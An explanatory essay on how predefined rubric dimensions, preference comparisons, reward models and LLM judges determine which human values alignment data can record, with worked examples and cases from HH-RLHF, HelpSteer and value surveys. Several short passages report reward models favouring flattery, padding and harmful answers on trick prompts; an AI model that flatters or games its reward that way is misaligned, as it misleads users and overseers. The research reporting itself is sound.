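# How predefined rubric dimensions shape which human values alignment data can represent

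## How human judgments become alignment data

Alignment data are records of what people think of the output of AI models. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these records to train a model towards responses that people want, and to test whether the training worked. For most of these records, an annotator reads a prompt and one or more responses, then compares, rates or checks the responses. Developers usually decide in advance which qualities the annotator should judge, such as helpfulness, correctness or harmlessness. Each of these qualities is a dimension. A rubric is the full set of dimensions or smaller criteria, with any scales and weights. If people care about something the rubric leaves out, the data cannot show it separately, so the choice of rubric partly determines which differences between people a model can learn from.

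*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on this kind of training, contains an example that can illustrate all the common forms of data. A user has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking. Response A bluntly predicts that the user will be fine and advises running through the slides a few times, getting some sleep and overthinking less. Response B begins with sympathy, then suggests practicing once, choosing one or two points for the audience to remember, and resting. The advice is much the same, but B is warmer and about twice as long.

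### A choice between two responses

Pairwise comparison is popular because people find it far easier than giving consistent scores. The annotator picks one of two responses, and the dataset records the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, but not the reason for the choice. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Lambert notes that even then, developers have reduced the answer to a win or loss before training on it.

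Training produces far too many responses for people to judge each one, so developers fit a reward model: a language model altered to output a single number for any prompt and response. The usual method rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength p and sets the probability that A beats B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r turns this into

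P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it.

A developer fits the reward model by computing the probability that its current scores assign to each recorded choice, then adjusting the model to lower the average of −log(probability). Confidently ranking a pair the wrong way round adds a lot to this average, while ranking it correctly by a wide margin adds almost nothing. If 70 of 100 annotators choose B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85 points in B's favour, and this gap is all the reward model learns from their 100 judgments of the pair.

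The formula holds only under certain conditions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions and adds that real data often violate them:

- Preferences are transitive: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- A single number per response determines the preference.
- Only the difference between the two numbers matters.
- Comparisons are independent of one another, with no effect from who made them.

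Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that when a single score cannot reproduce the choices, fitting finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the observed choice rates, with each pair weighted by how often the dataset compares it. Suppose that two thirds of annotators prefer response A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts a 50–50 split for every pair despite the two-thirds majorities.

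### Ratings on named dimensions

In attribute rating, annotators score each response separately on several dimensions, often from 1 to 5. If the dimensions are helpfulness, correctness and concision, an annotator might give response A scores of 3, 4 and 5, and response B scores of 5, 4 and 3. These scores are more informative than a bare choice between the two because they show where each response is stronger.

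Most training methods still need a single score or a single preferred response. With the same ratings, the two responses tie at 4.0 under a simple average, but B wins by 4.25 to 3.75 if helpfulness counts double. Developers can also turn ratings back into comparisons. A common method, described by Lambert, pairs the highest-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. The reward model then no longer receives the separate dimensions unless the developer keeps them alongside the comparisons.

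Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, a position paper on disagreement between annotators, that pairwise choices tend to favour assertive or rhetorically striking responses, while ratings preserve finer differences of opinion. They recommend collecting several kinds of feedback together.

### Rubrics and LLM judges

A rubric can also consist of criteria, each a single checkable item. Many criteria apply to only one prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt in which a museum curator wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. Five of its ten criteria are "hard rules", such as giving exactly five artifacts, and the other five are looser principles, such as avoiding irrelevant detail.

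A rubric for the presentation prompt might look like this. The criteria and weights are invented for illustration.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests something the user can do tonight | 3 | yes | yes |
| Acknowledges the user's distress | 2 | no | yes |
| Stays under 30 words | 1 | yes | no |
| Dismisses the user's worry | −2 | yes | no |
| Score | | (3 + 1 − 2) / 6 = 0.33 | (3 + 2) / 6 = 0.83 |

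The calculation is a weighted sum, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) writes as r = Σ w_k · s_k, where s_k is the score on criterion k and w_k is its weight. Dividing by 6, the total of the positive weights, follows *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric scoring that also clips results to between 0 and 1. The result can be used directly as the reward in training, instead of the output of a reward model fitted to comparisons.

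*V-Rubrics* (2026), on training models that answer questions about images, uses a veto rule in which one confirmed violation of a "pitfall" criterion cancels the credit from all other criteria. Under that rule, response A would score zero for dismissing the worry. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares an explicit weighted sum with giving a language model the whole rubric and having it return a single overall score, which doesn't show how much each criterion contributed.

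A person can check the criteria, but at scale a language model, called an LLM judge, usually does this instead. Rao and Callison-Burch have the judge assess each criterion in a separate request so that its verdict on one does not influence the others. The judge must give a short reason and may answer that it cannot tell. The software accepts criteria with yes-or-no answers, ordered levels or unordered categories.

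In early 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch tested how well a model could stand in for human graders. They had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, judge university chemistry answers that people had already marked against 27 yes-or-no criteria. It matched the human verdict in 78.0% of 819 decisions, and in 80.7% after seeing five marked examples. They also had two models from different companies score research reports against 931 criteria. The two agreed on 78.5% of the individual verdicts. They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, but on 14 to 15% of those about listing items or going into depth. Newer models may well do better, but a judge still has to interpret each written criterion, and some kinds leave more room for interpretation than others.

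Rubrics have spread quickly. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists 28 rubric-based benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) in areas including medicine, law, finance, audio editing and scientific research. All but one score separate dimensions or individual items instead of giving a single overall grade. The largest set of criteria in the table has 48,562 items, written by 262 physicians. Because the table is a representative selection of only rubric-based benchmarks, it cannot show what share of all testing works this way.

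The same survey describes how rubrics moved from testing into training, where they supply rewards for tasks such as writing or medical advice, whose answers a program cannot check. Commercial-scale developers have followed, and Shan and Shao find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for four large Chinese models, Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. The GLM-5 report lists instruction following, expressiveness, creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues as criteria for chat and role-playing data. Shan and Shao caution that developers often document these practices only in part.

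### Preferences, values and constructs

All these records concern particular responses. A value is something broader: a thing that a person holds to be important and that guides judgments across many situations, such as candour, faith or autonomy. (Lambert points out that the word has a second meaning in reinforcement learning, a numerical estimate of future reward. The two have nothing to do with each other.)

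A preference for B over A does not reveal the value behind it. One annotator may choose B out of concern for kindness, another because B contains a more specific plan. Two people who both prize honesty could also disagree about this pair, one choosing B because A's promise that all will be fine has no basis, the other choosing A because B's sympathy sounds like padding. Xu and colleagues make the general point that annotators differ in how they weigh factual accuracy, concision, empathy and tone, and that such differences are not errors. Paid annotators also work from detailed instructions, and Lambert treats it as an open question whether they follow those instructions or their own values. To infer values from choices, a researcher needs either the annotator's reasons or a pattern of choices across many prompts.

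Social scientists call the concept that a measure is meant to capture, such as helpfulness, a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which the measure captures that concept. If annotators rate long answers as helpful regardless of their content, the scores partly measure length and are less valid as a measure of helpfulness.

Annotators can agree on a score that measures the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues describe a study that compared rubric scores with business conversion rates, the share of users who went on to take the action a company wanted. Criteria related to user trust predicted these rates, but criteria related to technical capability did not. They also report that on expert legal tasks, pairwise comparisons recovered the true order of quality far better than rubric scores did (rank correlations of 0.908 and 0.150, where 1 would be perfect). This one result from law does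 not show that comparison is the better method everywhere, but it is evidence against the idea that splitting a judgment into explicit criteria automatically makes it more valid.

### Four points of choice

A designer shapes the data at four points: the prompts, the candidate set, the dimensions or instructions, and the rule that combines scores.

Prompts determine what people can disagree about. The presentation prompt leaves far more room for differences in tone than a request for the boiling point of ethanol. Some prompts almost entirely determine the basis for judgment. Lambert gives the example of a request for a poem in which every sentence must start with the letter g. A developer can create a preference pair automatically by generating one poem with the constraint and one without, and the resulting "preference" is for obeying the constraint.

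The candidate set consists of the responses that an annotator sees for one prompt. Lambert stresses that the chosen response is only better than the alternatives shown, and that all of the candidates may be wrong. If the developer had paired B with another sympathetic answer, the choice between them would have given no information about bluntness. Developers also tend to draw candidates from the current family of models, because a model trains more effectively on comparisons of its own output. The range of candidates then depends on how that family writes.

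Dimensions and instructions specify what the annotator or judge should look for. This applies to pairwise comparison too, because "choose the more helpful response" and "choose the more honest response" are different tasks. In the rubric above, deleting the two lines about the user's feelings leaves positive weights of 3 and 1. Response A, the blunt answer, then wins with 4/4 against 3/4 for response B.

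Changing the combining rule can reverse the result even when the criteria stay the same. With the full rubric restored, raising the weight on brevity from 1 to 5 gives A 6/10 and B 5/10. Developers also combine judgments from different people. Xu and colleagues observe that the major public preference datasets either have a single annotator per item or merge several annotators' answers into one consensus label. If 70 of 100 annotators choose B and the developer stores the majority verdict, the dataset records only that B beat A, just as it would if all 100 had agreed.

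## What a fixed list of dimensions can and cannot record

A rule for combining scores can only use the scores it is given, so if two responses differ in something people care about but the rubric scores them identically, no set of weights can separate them. Linear algebra shows exactly which differences are lost this way. It also distinguishes omission, where a value has no dimension of its own and goes unrecorded, from conflation, where one score covers several distinct values.

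### Scores as a projection

Suppose people's values concern k features of a response, such as how accurate, clear, blunt or religious it is. A list of k numbers, φ, describes these features. A rubric with d dimensions turns φ into d scores. In the simplest model, each score is a weighted sum of the features, so the scores are Sφ, where S is a table of weights with a row for each dimension and a column for each feature.

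Now change the response by some amount v, so that its features become φ + v. The new scores are

S(φ + v) = Sφ + Sv

A change v leaves every score the same if Sv = 0. When d is smaller than k, there are at least k − d independent changes of this kind. For example, if responses vary in twelve ways that matter to people and the rubric has five dimensions, at least seven independent kinds of change do not affect the scores. A shadow loses information in a similar way, because it has only two dimensions and solid objects of very different depth can cast the same one.

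A feature is omitted when its column in S contains only zeros. If religiosity is omitted, for example, a writer could make the response far more or less religious without changing the scores. Conflation can occur without any zeros, as when a dimension takes half its score from one feature and half from another. Raising either feature alone raises the score, but raising one by a point and lowering the other by a point leaves it unchanged, so the dimension cannot record a trade of one value for the other.

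The same algebra applies to the people who judge responses. Suppose a person's overall liking for a response is a weighted sum of its features, with weights θ. A developer who has only the rubric scores can reproduce that person's ranking of all possible responses only if θ is a weighted sum of the rows of S. If two people differ only in how much they want religious content, and no row of S gives any weight to religious content, the developer can reproduce the ranking of at most one of them.

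A rubric with many criteria may produce few independent scores. *PReMISE* (2026) estimates from the pattern of a rubric's scores across prompts how many independent directions it uses. Auto-Rubric, a method that derives rubrics from preference data, produced 20 criteria that used only ten independent directions. On an average prompt, only 3% of those criteria applied.

### Omission: two consolations

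A user writes that their mother has died and asks for comfort. Two candidate responses give the same correct details of a bereavement service in equally plain language. One adds that the mother is at peace with God, and the other that she lives on in the people who loved her. Of the annotators, 60% want the religious consolation and 40% want the secular one.

If the rubric has two dimensions, accuracy and clarity, both responses might get 4 and 5. The ratings then show no difference between them.

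Pairwise choices can show a difference between two responses. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators strongly prefer a religious response and the other 40 strongly prefer the alternative. The Bradley–Terry model turns their choices into a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 in favour of the religious response. The gap would be the same if all 100 annotators found the religious response slightly better and each picked it six times in ten. It therefore looks like a mild difference in quality, though nobody in the divided group holds that view. If the group had split evenly, the gap would be zero, just as it would be if every annotator were indifferent.

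A developer could tell the two situations apart by recording who made each choice and showing every annotator several similar pairs. Each annotator in the divided group would nearly always favor the same side, while the choices of annotators with a mild shared preference would vary from pair to pair.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes a systematic tilt in a reward that comes from checking answers against a known solution, which means that someone specified the check badly, from a tilt in a reward based on preferences, which reflects the population that gave the feedback. The 0.405 gap is of the second kind. If 40% of the annotators wanted the religious consolation, the gap would be −0.405 for the same two texts. With either gap, a system that always picks the higher-scoring response gives every mourner the same kind of comfort.

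### Conflation: two ideas of a fair bonus

Four colleagues who did unequal amounts of work on a project ask how to divide a bonus. One response recommends equal shares. On a scale from 1 to 5, it scores 5 for equality and 1 for rewarding contribution. Another recommends shares in proportion to hours worked and scores 1 and 5. A third avoids the question and scores 3 on both.

A rubric with a single "fairness" dimension that averages equality and contribution gives all three responses a 3. An annotator who cares only about equality would score the first two responses four points apart, and one who cares only about contribution would score them four points apart in the opposite order. Giving fairness more weight does not separate the responses, because their fairness scores are identical.

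An uneven average instead favours one side of a real moral disagreement, and the label "fairness" doesn't show which side. If equality makes up 70% of the fairness score, for example, the equal split gets 3.8 and the proportional split 2.2.

### When a recorded dimension stands in for a missing one

An omitted value can also distort the dimensions that the rubric does include. Suppose that people like responses to be both concise and warm. Each point of concision adds 1 to their overall liking, and each point of warmth adds 0.5. The rubric records only concision. In the candidate responses, concise answers tend to be colder, so each extra point of concision comes with 0.4 points less warmth. A developer who fits a straight line to overall liking using concision alone will estimate its effect as

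1 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.8

Concision appears to matter less than it does, because it takes the blame for the missing warmth. Collecting more data of the same kind only makes the wrong number more precise. With a slope of +0.4, concision would get credit for warmth and the estimate would be 1.2. With any slope below −2, people would appear to dislike concision, although all of them value it. (This is the formula for ordinary linear regression. In a Bradley–Terry fit to choices, the first estimate would fall a little below 0.8, because the remaining differences in warmth also act as noise.)

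*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates such a case using response length. A hidden variable, user engagement, raises both content quality and length, while the simulated people care only about content. The fitted reward still gives length a positive weight, so padding a response raises its score. A statistical correction that removes the part of content and preference that length predicts brings the weight back to about zero. The correction works because the simulation includes measurements of both content and length, so a developer who never recorded warmth could not make the same correction for it.

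### Hidden context and the Borda count

In the consolation example, each annotator's choice depends on whether they want religious comfort, but the data doesn't record this. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgments but isn't an input to the reward model. It could be the annotator's identity, a hasty mistake, or the instructions the annotator was given.

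They proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on such data ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average share of choices it wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

The Borda count has some odd consequences. Suppose we add a third response to the two consolations, a curt secular one that everybody finds worse than the warm secular one. The 60 annotators who want religious comfort rank the three, from best to worst, as religious, warm secular, curt. The other 40 rank them as warm secular, curt, religious.

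| Response | Wins against religious | Wins against warm secular | Wins against curt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Warm secular | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Curt secular | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The warm secular response now ranks first. A Bradley–Terry fit to these choices puts it about 0.3 points ahead of the religious one, which led by 0.405 when the dataset contained only those two. The order reversed without anyone changing their preferences, because the warm secular response had some easy wins against the curt one.

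Siththaranjan and colleagues use the example of a chatbot for college applicants to illustrate a different problem. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which slightly improves the majority's experience but seriously harms the students who need the money.

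More data would not solve this. Suppose that 80% of students lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20. The average effect is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2, so the chatbot should mention it. Now suppose the 20% gain only 2 units. The average effect is −0.4, so the chatbot should leave it out. If students choose what benefits them more, every student makes the same choice in both cases, and the two datasets are identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone.

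The fitted scores do rank responses by average utility if hidden context acts as noise that shifts people's judgments independently for each response, with the same distribution every time (given a mild condition on the shape of the noise). Careless errors may come close to this, but disagreement about religion does not, because it is large for responses that mention God and close to zero for a recipe.

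Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count is equivalent to converting each person's utility for a response into a percentile among all responses and averaging the percentiles. This limits the effect of strong feelings, so it gives too little weight to the student whose education depends on the grant. But they point out that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too. They mention the known weakness that participants in Borda voting can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

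Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, has the reward model output a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. In one version the output is a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced scores. In both, the spread represents disagreement that would remain with unlimited data. A summary figure, r², gives the share of all variation in scores that the responses themselves explain, and the rest comes from hidden context.

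In an artificial test, the "responses" were numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone valued a number below 0.8 at its face value. Half the people valued a number of 0.8 or higher at double its face value, and the other half valued it at zero. Ordinary reward learning closely followed the Borda count, while the distributional model gave wide spreads for the numbers above 0.8.

The researchers then analyzed HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The mean-and-deviation version gave an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the two combined. The model had no label for which instruction applied, so the drop revealed a conflict that nobody had marked in the data.

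The spread also helped reduce the preference for harmful responses. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. The version that uses fixed scores reduced this to 13.4% when it scored each response by the bottom of its range, but accuracy at predicting which answers people found helpful fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

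A wide spread shows that people disagree about a response, but not which value divides them. The formula also treats the scores of A and B as independent draws, so the model cannot learn that the people who like the religious consolation are the same people who dislike the secular one. A 60–40 split on a single pair fixes only the ratio inside Φ, at about 0.25, which could mean a small gap with little disagreement or a large gap with a lot of it. The model therefore has to infer the spread from comparisons of each response with many others.

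### The Chinese Value Survey

Researchers who measure values with questionnaires faced the problem of omitted values long before AI developers did. A questionnaire's items, much like a rubric's dimensions, fix in advance which values the answers can show.

In the 1970s the Dutch social scientist Geert Hofstede analysed more than 100,000 questionnaires on work values from IBM employees in 40 countries. The country averages varied along four dimensions, which he named power distance, uncertainty avoidance, individualism versus collectivism, and masculinity versus femininity. In a published keynote on the nationality of theories, Hofstede (2019) recalls that the psychologist Michael Bond had given a different questionnaire to students in nine countries. Its country averages also produced four dimensions, each of which correlated with one of Hofstede's. The two men were pleased, but they wondered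 how far the match reflected the Western minds of the researchers. The match alone could not settle this, because two questionnaires that omit the same values can still agree.

Bond, who worked in Hong Kong, therefore designed a new questionnaire, the 40-item Chinese Value Survey, with Chinese colleagues. Students in 23 countries completed it, and the team published the results in 1987. The country averages again produced four dimensions. Three correlated with dimensions Hofstede had found, but the fourth had no counterpart in the IBM data. *Hofstede's Fifth Dimension* (Minkov and Hofstede, 2012) lists the items that defined it. Perseverance, thrift, ordering relationships by status and having a sense of shame were at one end. Personal steadiness, protecting one's "face", respect for tradition and returning favours were at the other. The dimension correlated with national economic growth,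 and Hofstede later added it to the model as long-term orientation.

The Chinese survey, written by local authors, covered a dimension that the other questionnaire had missed, but nothing in it corresponded to uncertainty avoidance. Hofstede attributes both absences to questionnaires that did not include the relevant questions.

Minkov and Hofstede later showed that a survey's items matter more than its origin. They searched the World Values Survey, which grew out of a European project, for items resembling the Chinese ones, and analysed ten of them across 38 countries. One of the two resulting factors correlated with the original dimension at −0.81 in the 13 countries with both scores (the sign is negative because the scale was reversed). A survey with Western roots could therefore measure the dimension, but the researchers knew which items to look for only because the Chinese survey had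 already identified it.

In *A Reconsideration of Hofstede's Fifth Dimension*, Minkov, Bond and colleagues (2018) argue that long-term orientation lacks theoretical coherence, and propose a statistically similar dimension based on data from 54 countries. The Chinese items picked up a real pattern, but even researchers who had helped to establish it came to doubt that they had described it well. The 1987 result also concerns country averages, whereas annotators are individuals. Montag, Ko and Sindermann (2022) studied individual differences by giving the survey to 1,548 people in German, English and Chinese versions. The best structure they found had 29 items and only two factors, and they still considered the fit less than optimal.

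### How fairness became two dimensions

In a well-documented case from moral psychology, a single dimension, fairness, conflated two values. Moral foundations theory originally held that people everywhere share five basic moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) to different degrees. Researchers have used its 30-item questionnaire in hundreds of studies. Critics objected that the theory neglected concerns about equality, and other work suggested that the belief that everyone should receive the same is separable from the belief that people should receive what they have earned.

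In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues replaced fairness with two foundations, equality and proportionality. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes the people psychologists usually study.) The team wrote 116 candidate items, tested them on 3,360 people in five populations, and kept 50. A second study, of 3,902 people in 19 further populations, cut these to the final 36, six for each foundation. A third study, of 1,410 people, compared the new questionnaire with the old one and with other scales.

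People's scores on equality and proportionality were only weakly correlated, which suggests that the two are separate values. The correlation averaged 0.21 across the 19 populations, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium, where the scores were almost unrelated, to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. In a model that included all six foundations, equality predicted more left-wing views (a coefficient of −0.57) and proportionality more right-wing ones (+0.30). A single fairness score would mix the two values, much as the fairness dimension in the bonus example did.

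Some draft items fitted neither half. One, which is not in the final questionnaire, was that lawmakers should above all make sure everyone is treated fairly. A supporter of equal incomes and a supporter of merit pay could both agree with that. Items like this are easy to agree with, and the answers reveal little about what a person means by "fairly".

The team decided to split fairness into equality and proportionality before collecting data, and wrote items to fit that split. The study therefore confirms that people can tell the two values apart, but not that fairness has exactly two parts. The foundations also group differently across populations. In a US sample, equality grouped with care, while proportionality grouped with loyalty, authority and purity. In 16 of the 19 other populations, all six foundations formed a single group.

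Giving a value its own dimension doesn't guarantee that its scores are comparable across populations either. The researchers tested whether each item worked the same way in every population. For purity, 39.5% of the parameters that set an item's baseline differed between populations, above the conventional limit of 25%. People in different countries could therefore be equally concerned with purity and still get different scores.

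### Where information gets through anyway

The argument from Sφ holds strictly for scores, but human annotators don't always behave like a table of weights. Someone who doesn't believe in God may mark the religious consolation down for accuracy. Teachers and examiners know the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression affects the marks for individual criteria. Values without their own dimension can affect the scores in this way, but they are recorded under a dimension meant for something else.

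Choices between whole responses are less restricted than scores on fixed dimensions, because any of the k features may affect which response an annotator picks, even if no one has named that feature. A researcher who later suspects that religion matters can label the old responses as religious or secular, check who chose which, and find the 60–40 split. No number of accuracy and clarity scores would reveal it. The split is lost from the choice data only if the dataset drops the annotators' identities or the developer keeps only the fitted reward.

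*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the legal comparison mentioned earlier, in which choices outperformed rubric scores. Practising lawyers supplied 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices on the same 30 tasks, and the choices took less than half the time. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to each task at three levels of quality, so the intended order did not depend on either method. Choices had a smaller advantage on individual judgments than on the overall ranking. On individual judgments, choices scored 0.669 on a win-rate measure and rubrics scored 0.542.

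Yang and colleagues note that rubrics can miss qualities their writers did not anticipate, especially those that experts recognise but struggle to put into words. That would be omission in the sense used here. But the experiment does not isolate this cause, because comparing is also easier than scoring. Choices also have a drawback, which is that once a developer has combined them into a ranking, it is hard to work out which qualities produced it.

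A rubric can also capture an omitted feature indirectly if that feature correlates with a recorded one. At a correlation of 0.8, the recorded scores account for 64% of the omitted feature's variation (the square of 0.8), so a rubric without warmth may still capture much of it through helpfulness. Weak correlations capture much less. At the average correlation that Atari and colleagues found between people's scores for equality and proportionality, one accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other, though the figure would be 22% in the United Arab Emirates.

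This kind of recovery works only while the correlation holds, and training can break it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes reward models that rely on several correlated features, such as length, expressed confidence and agreement with the user, each of which carries some information about quality. If a developer penalises only length, training shifts towards the features correlated with it, most likely flattery and confidence. A uniform penalty on length can also remove useful content. A stand-in for a missing value is therefore least reliable when a developer trains a model to maximise it.

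Sometimes a rubric is meant to discard information. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) studies reward models that work only from rubric scores and argues, using gender discrimination as its test case, that they have less capacity to learn a bias that depends on information outside the rubric. Including a dimension can also help, because researchers can then see its weight and change it. When the researchers fitted such a model to the preferences of Gemma, a Google model that had followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude, it gave flattery a positive weight, although those principles discourage flattery. A larger penalty on flattery substantially reduced how much the ratings depended on whether users said they liked or disliked the same content.

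A column of zeros in S removes a person's gender in the same way that it removes a mourner's faith, so someone has to decide which features a rubric should leave out.

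## Who chooses the dimensions and what they have chosen

For most of the widely used alignment datasets, a small team of researchers, often at an AI company, decided which features of a response to record. Their papers give mainly practical reasons: short lists are easy to remember and apply, and certain qualities mattered for the tasks the team had in mind. The best-known lists did not start from public consultation, though OpenAI and others have since tried that approach.

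### Helpful, honest and harmless

One of the most widely copied lists comes from Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) called an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They chose these words for being simple and memorable, and because the three seemed to cover most of what they wanted from an aligned system.

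"Helpful", "honest" and "harmless" each cover several behaviors. A helpful assistant attempts the task concisely, asks for missing details and redirects ill-informed requests. An honest one gives accurate information, doesn't overstate its knowledge, and is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory language, refuses to assist with dangerous acts and takes care with sensitive advice. Askell and colleagues noted that ideas of harm vary between people and cultures, and that whoever deploys an AI must take responsibility for how they define alignment.

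In an appendix, "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" explains that its three dimensions, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, could collapse into one. If harm is never in a person's best interest, and withholding a benefit always counts as harm, then helpfulness and harmlessness amount to the same thing. Honesty could be included too, because people value it. The paper keeps three names because separate names draw attention to different failures. For the same reason, it considers a fourth, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to feedback and follows instructions as intended. This is a sensible way to write a checklist for engineers, but the paper doesn't claim that the list covers what people value. It also leaves open whether the assistant should match the priorities of users, developers or humanity.

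Four months later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the list to collect HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset discussed above. They deliberately left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmless" mostly to crowdworkers. In one task, workers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the other, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so the other response counted as the "harmless" choice. The first task produced about 118,000 comparisons and the second about 44,000.

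Honesty therefore had no task of its own. Bai and colleagues thought other techniques might teach it better. They told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts, and workers often preferred responses with links that didn't work. The team then tested a reward model trained on the data against a separate set of comparisons. Its three confident mistakes were all failures of honesty, in which it scored a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. In one case, the higher-scoring answer gave the United States 270 presidential electors (there are 538). Anthropic staff had written that answer, and the reward model was trained only on text written by models, so the answer's unfamiliar style may have contributed to the error.

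Anthropic left "helpful" and "harmful" undefined, so a very small group of workers made much of the choice about what they meant. When Anthropic reviewed its most prolific workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. It kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, without checking whether they agreed about what was helpful or harmful. On about 320 comparisons, workers and Anthropic researchers agreed around 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement was probably due to carelessness, and some may have come from different ideas of helpfulness, but the comparisons do not record what each worker took the word to mean.

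### The HelpSteer attributes

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) at the chip company NVIDIA took the opposite approach and named the qualities annotators should judge. In *HELPSTEER*, they had annotators rate each response from 0 to 4 on overall helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They objected that existing preference datasets did not specify what made one response more helpful than another, so a model could learn simply to write longer answers.

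The closest alternative was Open Assistant, a volunteer project whose ratings included quality, creativity and humour. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA left out creativity and humour, arguing that they help with stories but not with tasks such as classifying text, and could be counterproductive in formal business settings. They included correctness and coherence because users need both to trust a response. Their reasons for the other two dimensions were more indirect. They included complexity because people tend to trust experts, and verbosity because earlier studies had found that people prefer longer responses. They acknowledged that the list was not exhaustive.

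The choice of five attributes suited the problems the team was trying to fix. Models trained on Open Assistant data had made factual errors, rambled and oversimplified. They had also done poorly at rewriting, summarising, classifying, extracting information and answering questions from a supplied text, so the team collected many prompts for these tasks. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, wrote about half of the 10,459 prompts and supplied about 200 US annotators, who first had to pass a test on 35 sample responses. Humour rarely matters in tasks such as extracting a table from a report, but the dataset also included brainstorming and open-ended questions, which annotators rated on the same five attributes.

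HelpSteer2, the next version, kept all five attributes. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) then added a direct choice between the two responses to each prompt, with a written justification. In that paper, a reward model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while one trained on all five attributes scored 92.4. The gap is small, and the test mostly pairs a clearly better response with a worse one, so the result provides little evidence about whether the other four ratings preserve differences in values.

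*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 samples judged by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Annotators gave an overall preference and justified it in a sentence or two. The designers still chose what mattered, but they now did so through the instructions, which extended the earlier guidelines. Annotators were told to penalise replies in the wrong language and to check whether code had enough comments and followed established style.

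The labelling company can also influence the results. Scale AI's annotators, who handled the general, science and code samples, tended to call one response "better". Annotators at Translated, who handled the multilingual samples, gave more hedged answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to make stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier.

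### Lists applied by a model, by participants and by physicians

UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset from Cui and colleagues, replaced human annotators with GPT-4, an OpenAI model. It covers 64,000 prompts with four responses each, rated on helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Other developers later averaged the four scores to choose a preferred response. Using one model makes it cheap to rate this many responses, but it means the whole dataset depends on how that model applies terms like "helpful". The HelpSteer team found such ratings hard to trust, particularly where nobody had checked them by hand.

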